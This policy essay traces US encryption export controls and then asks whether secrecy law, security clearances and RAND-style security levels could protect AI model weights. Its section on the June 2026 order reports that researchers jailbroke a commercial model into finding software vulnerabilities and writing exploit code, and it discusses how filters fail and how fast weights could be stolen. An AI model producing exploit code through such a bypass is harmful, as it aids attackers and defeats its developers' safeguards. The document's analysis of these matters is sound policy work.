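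Two discoveries that governments kept secret show how long secrecy could last without a leak. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency, devised what was essentially RSA in 1973, and the MIT group reinvented it four years later. IBM researchers found a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, in 1974 and kept it quiet at the NSA's request. Two Israeli academics published it around 1990. A lead of about sixteen years is valuable, but neither agency could have known in advance whether it would get that long or only four years.

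### Encryption as a munition

By the early 1990s the argument had moved from papers to products. Encryption software was on the United States Munitions List alongside tanks and missiles, and a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. From 1992 officials quickly approved some mass-market programs if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and the 56-bit keys of the government's own standard had 65,536 times as many. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, took eight days on idle computers to find the 40-bit key to a message encrypted with the export version of Netscape's browser.

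Americans could legally buy stronger versions at home, but companies disliked maintaining two products, and foreign customers didn't want the weak one. The rules for exporting the same information also depended on the medium. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that printed the source code of several ciphers, but not of a floppy disk with the same code. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program by Phil Zimmermann, used this difference to export the program by printing it as books, shipping them to Europe and, in 1997, scanning more than 6,000 pages back into a computer. Prosecutors had investigated Zimmermann for nearly three years after PGP appeared on the internet, but dropped the case in January 1996 without charges.

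The Clinton administration tried persuasion in the domestic market. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed for telephones. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. With every call, the chip also sent its serial number and a copy of the call's key encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with a warrant could read the serial number, get the two halves from the agencies, recover the call's key and listen in.

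The cipher inside the chip was secret, so outsiders could not check it freely. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the part they could test. The chip validated each block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but the police would recover nothing. Few people apart from the government bought Clipper phones. Customers had little reason to, since they could get products that the American government couldn't open.

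### Why the controls gave way

In November 1996 President Clinton took commercial encryption off the munitions list and put its export under the Commerce Department, which weighs trade as well as security. Companies could then export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. Few customers wanted products with key recovery. In January 2000 the department dropped most of the remaining limits. A company could sell retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review, and anyone could post open source code after notifying the government.

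The supply of foreign encryption products did the most to change the policy. A 1999 survey by George Washington University found 805 such products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. Only American firms obeyed the U.S. controls, so the controls were moving sales abroad without keeping strong encryption from anyone who wanted it. In October 2000 the U.S. government itself chose a cipher designed by two Belgians as its new encryption standard.

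Commercial demand gave opponents of the controls political strength. Online shops could not take credit card numbers safely without encryption, and by 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the rules. The internet made enforcement hopeless, because one upload could put a program in every country. Litigation also mattered, but less. The rulings in *Bernstein* and *Junger* that source code can be speech increased the risk that the government would lose all of its controls, but it had begun to retreat before either appeals court ruled.

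Support for secrecy had also weakened among people who had seen the classified evidence. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended looser controls. Thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances and had received secret briefings. The committee concluded that the public could debate the policy properly without the classified material.

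The controls slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary software for most of a decade, and the NSA presumably read more foreign messages as a result. But they also left lasting damage. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick many browsers into using weak keys from the export-control era, which thousands of websites, including the NSA's own, still accepted.

### The dispute of December 2026

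The NSA is now trying to control research that breaks codes. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two attacks its researchers had found with an AI model, one on a proposed signature scheme and one on a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at such work. The world was already replacing its old codes with post-quantum ones, designed to resist future quantum computers, and published attacks would show which of the new ones could be trusted.

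On December 2 the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had privately disclosed further discoveries, this time about cryptography already in use. The officials said in a joint statement that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum codes, and eight large technology companies backed the call. The NSA did not name the affected systems (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

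Within days, reporters learned that the NSA had also asked for a halt. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. Its two anonymous sources said that Google's work stopped in November, and one said that Anthropic had been waiting since October. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) was less sure that every company had complied. According to VandeHei, the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

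The NSA is also considering rules that would come closer to a born-secret regime than anything Inman obtained. According to Geo News, people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see any significant finding first, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The statutes that Inman found inadequate still provide no obvious power to require clearances for privately funded mathematics, so for now the agency depends on the companies' consent.

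In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses do not affect the government's post-quantum standards. The statement did not mention a pause. The companies have restricted access to the findings, are not publishing their methods, and are adding safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop new attacks. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum codes by the first half of 2027, several years early.

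The two companies also endorsed Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, supports careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), particularly when defenders need time to repair a system. But she distinguishes being careful about publishing discoveries from slowing the research itself. People trust a code because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and she doubts that mathematical findings can be contained within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption, so she has an interest in confidence in the field, though her argument is standard among cryptographers.

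Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, goes further and argues that telling the companies to stop is unwise and won't work. He told Reuters that foreign AI companies would freely do the research that American ones could not. One of the Reuters sources said that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind, while the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. The other said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if it was classified. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sided with the government, saying encryption was a special case in which officials were right to decide who sees what and when.

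The agency's request is easier to defend than its proposed rules. A short halt while defenders replace a weak code causes little disruption and may prevent real harm. A permanent right to the first look would give a codebreaking agency early knowledge of every new flaw, and the agency would sometimes have a reason to delay the repair. The 1981 system at least had an outside committee and let authors publish. The current arrangement has no published standard and no known appeal process, but the NSA has found it far easier to persuade three companies than it once was to persuade a whole academic profession.

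### What carries over to weapons-capable models

The strongest reason for freeing encryption in 2000 was that it protects the people who use it. Criminals and foreign armies gained from its spread, but so did every bank, hospital and online shopper, and most of them used it only for defence. This reason does not apply to a model that can help make weapons, because instructions for making a nerve agent do not protect the people who follow them. Such a model may also be useful in medicine, but a company can sell much of that benefit through a filtered service without publishing the weights. The government's mistake on encryption therefore does not show that it is wrong about weapons uplift.

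Codebreaking research is a closer comparison, because a new attack helps criminals until somebody fixes the code. But engineers can replace a weak cipher with a better one, and a public warning gives them a reason to do it quickly. There is no equivalent fix for a new virus that infects human lungs. Vaccines, better air filtration and screening of DNA orders would all help, but they take longer to deploy than a software update and protect fewer people. Goldwasser's first argument, that open attack makes a system stronger, is therefore weak for biology.

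Her second argument applies to AI models almost unchanged. An American secrecy law would not have stopped the foreign sellers of encryption in 1999, and it would not stop a foreign company from publishing a model with the same weapons capability as a restricted American one. Far fewer organisations can train a leading model today than could write an encryption program then, so the law might delay the spread of that capability. If the gap with China is about 90 days, the delay would last only months unless foreign developers also agreed to withhold such models. A delay of months would still be useful if vaccine makers or DNA suppliers had a specific job to finish in that time.

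Once a copy of a model's weights leaked, stopping its spread online would be as hard as it was for PGP. Before a leak, the size of the file makes the weights easier to control. Zimmermann's supporters could carry his program across a border as a stack of books, but a trillion weights, printed at a thousand to a page, would fill a billion pages. The government lost control of encryption partly because thousands of people could write it themselves. It would have a better chance of controlling unpublished weights held by a handful of companies.

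## What would clearances and secure sites demand of an AI company?

A handful of companies can keep their unpublished weights secret only if they can stop foreign intelligence services from copying them. To prevent such copying, a born-secret law would require security clearances and guarded sites, as existing rules do for companies that handle Restricted Data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data*, the Energy Department decides which companies may see secret data on civil uses of atomic energy. The department's *Safeguarding of Restricted Data by Access Permittees* (2017) sets out how they must protect it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies similar rules to the companies it licenses, such as operators of enrichment plants, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility Security Clearance and Safeguarding of National Security Information and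 Restricted Data*.

These rules are the closest existing template for AI, but Congress could not simply apply them. They don't cover Top Secret information, and the Energy Department's permits exclude weapon design. The department also has little experience with private permit holders. By its own count, there have historically been "between zero and five."

### Clearing people and buildings

The Energy Department's L clearance requires a Tier 3 investigation, which is also used for ordinary Secret clearances, and gives access to Confidential Restricted Data. A Q clearance requires the deeper Tier 5 investigation, which is also used for Top Secret, and gives access to Secret Restricted Data as well. Applicants must prove that they are US citizens, according to the *Requirements and Policies Manual* of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an Energy Department lab. The Pentagon sometimes gives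 foreign specialists limited access to ordinary secrets, but not to Restricted Data.

Even a cleared employee may see only the information their job requires. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines this "need-to-know" as a need for particular information to help with a "lawful and authorized governmental function".

The company also needs approval, so it sends the government a security plan that includes a floor plan, and officials survey the site. For a facility clearance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also reviews foreign ownership, control or influence, and requires clearances for the most senior manager and for a facility security officer, who must be a US citizen. Other directors need clearances unless the board formally resolves to keep them away from all secrets and from any position where they could affect how the company handles secrets.

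The company would have to keep classified documents in locked containers or approved vaults. A data centre is too big for a vault, so it would have to become a security area, with a physical barrier, a cleared person at each unlocked entrance during working hours, and patrols or approved alarms at night. The Energy Department must approve every computer and network that stores or processes Restricted Data. The company must log access to Secret material, and officials may inspect its premises and records whenever they think it necessary.

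If the department decides that a company's possession of the data endangers national security, the company must immediately hand over all of it. An AI company could lose its main product under that rule, which is a bigger loss than the files a reactor company would have to give up.

### How long a clearance takes

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, does most federal background investigations. According to ClearanceJobs, a news site for cleared workers, a defence contractor's employee now waits an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126. A Secret clearance takes 197 days. The Energy Department makes its own decisions on Q and L clearances, so these figures are only a guide to what an AI company would face.

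Some official figures are much lower. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 60 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, and 40 for moderate-risk ones, but these figures cover only the investigation and leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The trend is hard to judge because ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reported 227 and 156 days in March for the fastest 90 per cent of contractors' cases, whereas the newer averages include the slowest cases too. GAO has also found errors in the government's timing statistics for 2024, some caused by a calculation mistake at DCSA.

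The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 per cent of people being vetted can start work after a preliminary decision. That would be only a limited help to an AI company, because a new engineer could start work but would still have no access to the secret weights.

### Researchers who are not citizens

Citizenship would be a bigger obstacle than the wait for clearances. No leading developer publishes the nationality of its staff. About 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to a CSET figure cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. This is the best available figure, but it overstates the problem because it includes naturalised citizens, who can get clearances, and Americans who studied abroad.

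Figures on China have a similar weakness. Just Security reports that 38 per cent of researchers at leading AI conferences took their first degree in China. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen* (2025) gives nearly 50 per cent for a more select group. Both rely on the research group MacroPolo, and neither figure shows researchers' current citizenship or employer. A substantial minority of a leading developer's researchers, and possibly a majority, probably could not hold a Q or L clearance. A Commerce Department licensing order had a similar effect in June 2026, when it led Anthropic to cut off its foreign employees from two of its models.

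Naturalised citizens could also have trouble getting clearances. Under government guidelines, officials consider foreign influence and foreign preference, so a researcher with parents in Shanghai might wait longer than a colleague with parents in Ohio, and might be refused.

### Investors, landlords and former employees

A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest has the power to affect its management in a way that could expose secrets or harm classified work. This power counts even if it is never used, and it can come from shares, a contract or something else. A foreign state investment fund with a board seat might have it, as might a foreign lender or chip supplier with rights over the company's plans, but a foreign pension fund with a tiny holding would not.

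Being publicly traded would not by itself disqualify an AI company, since many large defence contractors are. But the company would have to monitor who owns its shares and report significant changes to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within 30 days. Foreign owners can sometimes keep their shares if they give up their influence. The Pentagon's rules for contractors, for instance, allow cleared Americans to vote a foreign owner's shares. Even foreign control does not always disqualify a company. Urenco runs its enrichment plant in New Mexico under agreements between the governments concerned.

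Rented data centres would cause more practical trouble. Under the Energy Department's rules, a permit holder may send Restricted Data only to people with approved facilities, so a cloud company that stored the weights would need its own approval and its own cleared technicians. Anyone else who entered the area would need an escort. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also requires a company to get approval before moving secret material to another building or even another room, and to request it at least 30 days ahead. AI developers often shift work between data centres far faster than that.

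AI researchers also change employers often. Moving a clearance within the Pentagon's system takes at most two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council. But government computers now check cleared people continuously, and ClearanceJobs reports that an unresolved alert can delay a move with no clear deadline. The new employer would also need a facility clearance. A researcher who left for a company without one could not use what she knew in her new job. A RAND study found that such know-how is much harder to contain than model weights.

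### A company with 4,000 employees

The effect of a clearance rule would depend mostly on how many people needed access. The table shows the effect on an imaginary company with 4,000 employees. One assumption is that a law limited to weights and dangerous outputs would affect 10 per cent of them, while a law that also covered research would affect half. The other assumptions are that 40 per cent of the affected staff are not US citizens, that a tenth of the citizens already have a suitable clearance, and that the rest get one after 243 days.

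| | Law covers weights and outputs | Law also covers research |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who need access | 400 | 2,000 |
| Non-citizens, who could not get it | 160 | 800 |
| Citizens with a clearance already | 24 | 120 |
| Citizens who need a new clearance | 216 | 1,080 |
| Combined waiting time | 144 person-years | 719 person-years |

The company would not lose all of those person-years, since people could do other work while they waited. The waits would also run at the same time, so either law would delay the average employee by about eight months. But non-citizens would lose access for as long as they remained non-citizens. If the true share of non-citizens were 20 per cent, the law limited to weights would exclude 80 people, and at 60 per cent it would exclude 240.

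The government could probably handle the extra cases. Five companies of this size under the broader law would add 5,400 investigations to a DCSA backlog of more than 152,000, an increase of under 4 per cent. Officials could prioritize those cases without much harm to anyone else.

A company could reduce the number of people excluded by letting most engineers use the model through software that hides the weights. If only 40 people needed direct access, the rule would exclude about 16 of them.

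### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposes five security levels for model weights, defined by the kind of thief each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professionals making opportunistic attempts. SL3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. SL4 should stop most routine operations by leading state hacking groups, each of which can carry out more than a hundred a year. SL5 is meant for the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities.

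At SL5, a company would keep its weights on a completely isolated network, except when customers were using the model. It would supervise everyone with access, inspect devices regularly, buy hardware and software only from extremely reliable sources, and protect key staff from threats. RAND wants eight independent layers of security at this level, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. It also wants protection equal to what the government gives its most sensitive Top Secret intelligence.

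RAND based the levels on interviews with 32 experts, who disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL5 is therefore a target based on expert judgment, and nobody has tested it.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is trying to turn that target into detailed rules. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They assume an attacker with about 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. They would put the weights in "weight enclaves", closed areas inside a larger isolated network where only approved, digitally signed code can run.

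Hardware would also limit how fast data could leave an enclave. If the limit were one megabit a second, a thief would need at least three months to copy the weights of a leading model, which take up a terabyte or more.

| Subject | Nuclear rules | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | The government investigates citizens and grants Q or L clearances | The company vets its own staff in five tiers |
| Approval of the site | A federal agency | The company's security chief |
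| Owners and suppliers | The government reviews foreign ownership | The company vets investors, limits suppliers and tests hardware |
| Rooms | Barriers, cleared guards or approved alarms | Also radio shielding, interlocking doors and almost no windows |
| Working alone | One cleared person may control the material | Two authorised people must always be present |
| Computers | The government approves each system | No link to outside networks; only signed code can reach the weights |
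| Moving secrets | Couriers, registered mail or approved networks | Encrypted disks, or links too slow to carry the weights |
| Checks | Government inspections | Testers try to steal the weights |

The nuclear rules are stricter than the draft SL5 standard about vetting staff but less strict about securing machines. A company could obey every nuclear rule and still lose its model weights through a chip that a foreign agent had tampered with. Meeting the SL5 standard wouldn't prevent it from unknowingly hiring someone the FBI was already watching. A statute would therefore need to combine federal vetting with SL5's technical measures.

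The rule that two people must always be present would also be expensive. A room in use day and night would need two people there for all 168 hours of the week. That is 336 hours of work, or more than eight full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and sickness.

### How far away are developers?

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible", and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. In a later essay for IFP, a Washington think tank, members of the RAND team said they thought the country was still years away from being able to protect AI systems from hostile states. At the time, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

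Other evidence from 2025 and 2026 is similar. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold 2025) cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that the best current practice at leading developers falls short of that level. In the talk *Security*, the head of the task force said that model weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

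Some of the equipment isn't ready either. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of their protection, and that commercial chip makers don't design against physical attacks. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It is still building mock SL5 data centres with developers, according to *Lisa Thiergart*, MATS's profile of the task force's head.

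The IFP essay proposes that the government fund and own secure data centres and run them in partnership with companies. The full programme would cost tens of billions of dollars, so the government would start with small sites that could run models but not train them. These sites could also take in a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered after training that it was dangerous. A company whose half-trained model had just become secret would need such a site, but none exists yet.

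### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

A nuclear laboratory has already hosted commercial model weights on a classified network. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft would install the model together, and that researchers at the Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share it. Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network later that year. By August 28 the machine was running OpenAI's o3 model (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

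The laboratory planned to use Venado, then the world's nineteenth-fastest supercomputer, to study how plutonium ages and to work on safeguards against biological threats, among other projects. The announcement does not explain how the weights reached the machine, who could copy them, or whether any OpenAI employee needed a clearance.

The transfer shows that a large commercial model can run inside a classified system. It is weaker evidence about a born-secret law, because the secrets came from the laboratory. OpenAI was selling the public access to o3 and kept its own copies of the weights on ordinary commercial systems. Under a born-secret law, OpenAI would have to move every copy to an approved site. It would probably have to train the next version at one too, which is a much bigger job than running a finished model for three laboratories.

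### Can companies stop a state by themselves?

Supporters of federal clearances argue that a company cannot defend itself against a determined state. A private employer can check a candidate's degree and criminal record, but it can't tell whether the candidate's friend works for a foreign intelligence service, as the government sometimes can. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that companies lack the government's tools and legal powers, and calls for intelligence agencies to warn them about attempted theft. Arnold would go further and require federal clearances, government-audited data centres and a new classification system that treats high-risk models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

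State law can also hinder private vetting. California gives job candidates the right to a copy of certain background reports that outside investigators prepare. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can keep companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive details and send the company only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 already lists vetting help among the things federal agencies may offer AI companies. Thiergart and colleagues, who designed the private system, doubt it would be enough without the government.

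Clearances don't stop every insider. Klaus Fuchs and Edward Snowden both passed government vetting. Anne Neuberger, the National Security Agency's chief risk officer after Snowden's leaks, told AI Frontiers that the agency responded with extensive monitoring for unusual behaviour. It also began requiring two people to approve risky actions. A company could adopt both measures without requiring its staff to hold clearances.

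Critics of clearances worry most about losing talent. China recruits AI researchers around the world, and researchers who couldn't work on the best American models would have good reason to leave. Americans might leave too. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers who had to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, replied that SL5's strictest rules would affect only small groups, since most of a developer's work doesn't require direct access to the full weights. Nevo's reply is convincing for a law limited to weights, but not for one that also covered research.

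Even the narrower law would hamper safety research. Some researchers look for dangerous behaviour by examining a model's internal workings, which requires the weights. The draft SL5 standard puts this work inside the enclaves and bans interactive programming there. A researcher who normally tries twenty small experiments in an afternoon would have to wait for someone to test and sign each new piece of code.

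Outside critics would probably fare worst. A professor who doubted a company's safety claims might qualify for a clearance, but under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition she would have no "need to know" unless she was helping the government. Even if officials gave her access, she would have to sign a secrecy agreement and could not freely publish what she found. Congress could preserve some outside scrutiny by giving a few independent reviewers a right to clearances and access, and by requiring the government to publish an unclassified version of their findings.

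## Could a model under such a law still be sold?

A company could get security clearances for its staff, secure its data centres and still struggle to earn anything from a secret model, because it sells to customers over the internet, where classified data normally isn't kept. Every answer a developer sells comes from a server that holds a copy of the weights and can be reached over the network. A popular model needs many such servers, and some of them belong to other companies. Anthropic, for instance, also sells its Claude models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

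A classified network has no such connection to its customers. Precision Federal's *Classified AI*, a contractor's guide, places the weights, training data, prompt logs and developer's laptop inside the closed area, with no outbound internet. Cloud companies serve classified customers, but on a separate system for government users, according to Shakudo, another vendor. Some programmes that handle Restricted Data do not allow any outside host.

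One compromise would be to let text out of a guarded site through a link too slow to carry the weights out quickly. A one-megabit link, through which a thief would need three months to copy the weights, can carry roughly 20,000 English words a second. That is enough for about 500 customers if the model writes 40 words a second for each. Half a million simultaneous customers would need a thousand links, and a thief who controlled all of them could take the weights in just over two hours. The company could give each link its own enclave, so that a thief who broke into one would gain little, but it would then have a thousand copies of the weights to guard. *Open Questions*, a list that accompanies the draft SL5 standard, still lists the viability of network connections as an unsolved problem.

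### Four ways to use a secret model

The company could decline to sell the model and use it only inside a guarded building. Nobody outside could then trick it into giving a dangerous answer or train a copy on its replies. The company would lose its subscribers, but it could still sell products made with the model's help. A drug candidate designed there need not contain any weapons secret, although a cleared reviewer would have to check the paperwork before it left. Few investors would pay for a training run on those terms, and a company that expected them might stop training just below the threshold.

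Selling to cleared customers would recover some of the income. Companies have traded secret technology before, as Silex and its partners did with laser enrichment, but that trade had only a handful of buyers. A weapons laboratory could meet the conditions, and perhaps a large drug company with a cleared team and an approved room could too, but a university department with students from twenty countries could not. Foreign customers would have to wait for their governments to sign agreements with Washington.

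A filtered public service would keep far more of the income. Anthropic's Fable 5, the filtered version of the restricted Mythos 5, works this way. However, the weights must be on machines that customers can reach, if only indirectly, and a rival can train its own model on the replies, at least in subjects the filters allow.

Filters also fail. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that no developer appeared able to make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round its safeguards. If the law treated every weapons answer as a secret, one successful jailbreak would be an unlawful disclosure. To allow sales, Congress would have to tolerate a low failure rate, require companies to report and fix leaks, and punish only those that neglected to do so.

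The company could instead sell a weaker model with different weights and keep the strong one secret. A thief who broke into the public servers would get only the weaker model. The company couldn't sell its best model, though. If it had trained the weaker model on the strong one's answers, it would also have to test the weaker model. Anthropic already combines these methods. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 handles it.

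Under a law with two thresholds, filters seem adequate for a model that gives serious help only to novices. A model that would help a state weapons programme should stay on an isolated network, and the public should get a weaker model.

### The order of 12 June

The closest real test came in June 2026, when the US government decided for eighteen days who could use two commercial models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners on 9 June. American and British officials had reviewed Fable beforehand, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Then the US government learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case,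 to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

Accounts of the next few hours differ. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), a source familiar with the company said Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not previously heard about a national security threat.

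At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter privately notifies one company that it needs an export licence for a stated item or activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never sent one this broad. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, the central demand was that Anthropic get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

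A foreign person here means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered Anthropic's own employees on work visas. Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both for everyone.

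Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak exposed nothing special. In its tests, weaker public models found the same vulnerabilities, and even its small Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter.

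Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it had compared, while the government gave the public much less information. The dispute was also about hacking, and neither side's public case depended on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners.

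Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework plausible on its face, but thought much depended on what the government was controlling. Export law fits weights best, because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's weights never leave its servers, so a control on them would affect its foreign employees and not its customers. A model's dangerous answers might also qualify as technology, since the regulations define the term as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks.

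The case for export control is weakest when a customer simply uses a model. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a customer abroad gets access to a capability without possessing the technology. Commerce advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export-control law to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

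Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares the order with the rules on ordinary software. Under those rules, giving source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but giving them object code does not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source from it. Commerce might answer that customers can distil a model's abilities from its replies. The essay finds this unconvincing, because the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make sharing object code an export. That seems right under the present rules, though the distillation argument would be better put to Congress than to a judge.

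Officials also skipped some of the usual procedure. Four House members from both parties asked in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets for emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required. He explained that is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the process for licence applications. He described the practice fairly, but the members had asked about a separate requirement in the Act.

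A born-secret statute could control the weights and the dangerous answers directly, without treating a customer's question as an export or restricting ordinary use.

### Customers and allies

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, employed developers in Canada who used Fable. It sued the government on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It asked the court to vacate the order, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so there was little left for the court to block.

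Other customers had to search their own systems for the two models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents might be sending requests to Fable without any employee choosing it. A foreign employee could therefore use a controlled model without knowing it.

Allies got no better terms than adversaries. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney,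 compared dependence on a single AI supplier to the risks behind the 2008 financial crisis. The European Commission told Techzine that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners.

Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The fact that Americans also lost access to the models supports his view. A foreign hospital would still be wise to keep a second supplier.

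### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The list included more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. Commerce ended all the controls on 30 June, and Fable, which had stayed unavailable, returned to the public on 1 July.

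The main technical change was a new classifier, which blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. If Anthropic's tests were right, the classifier added little security, because an attacker could get the same help from a weaker model. Anthropic reports that testers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

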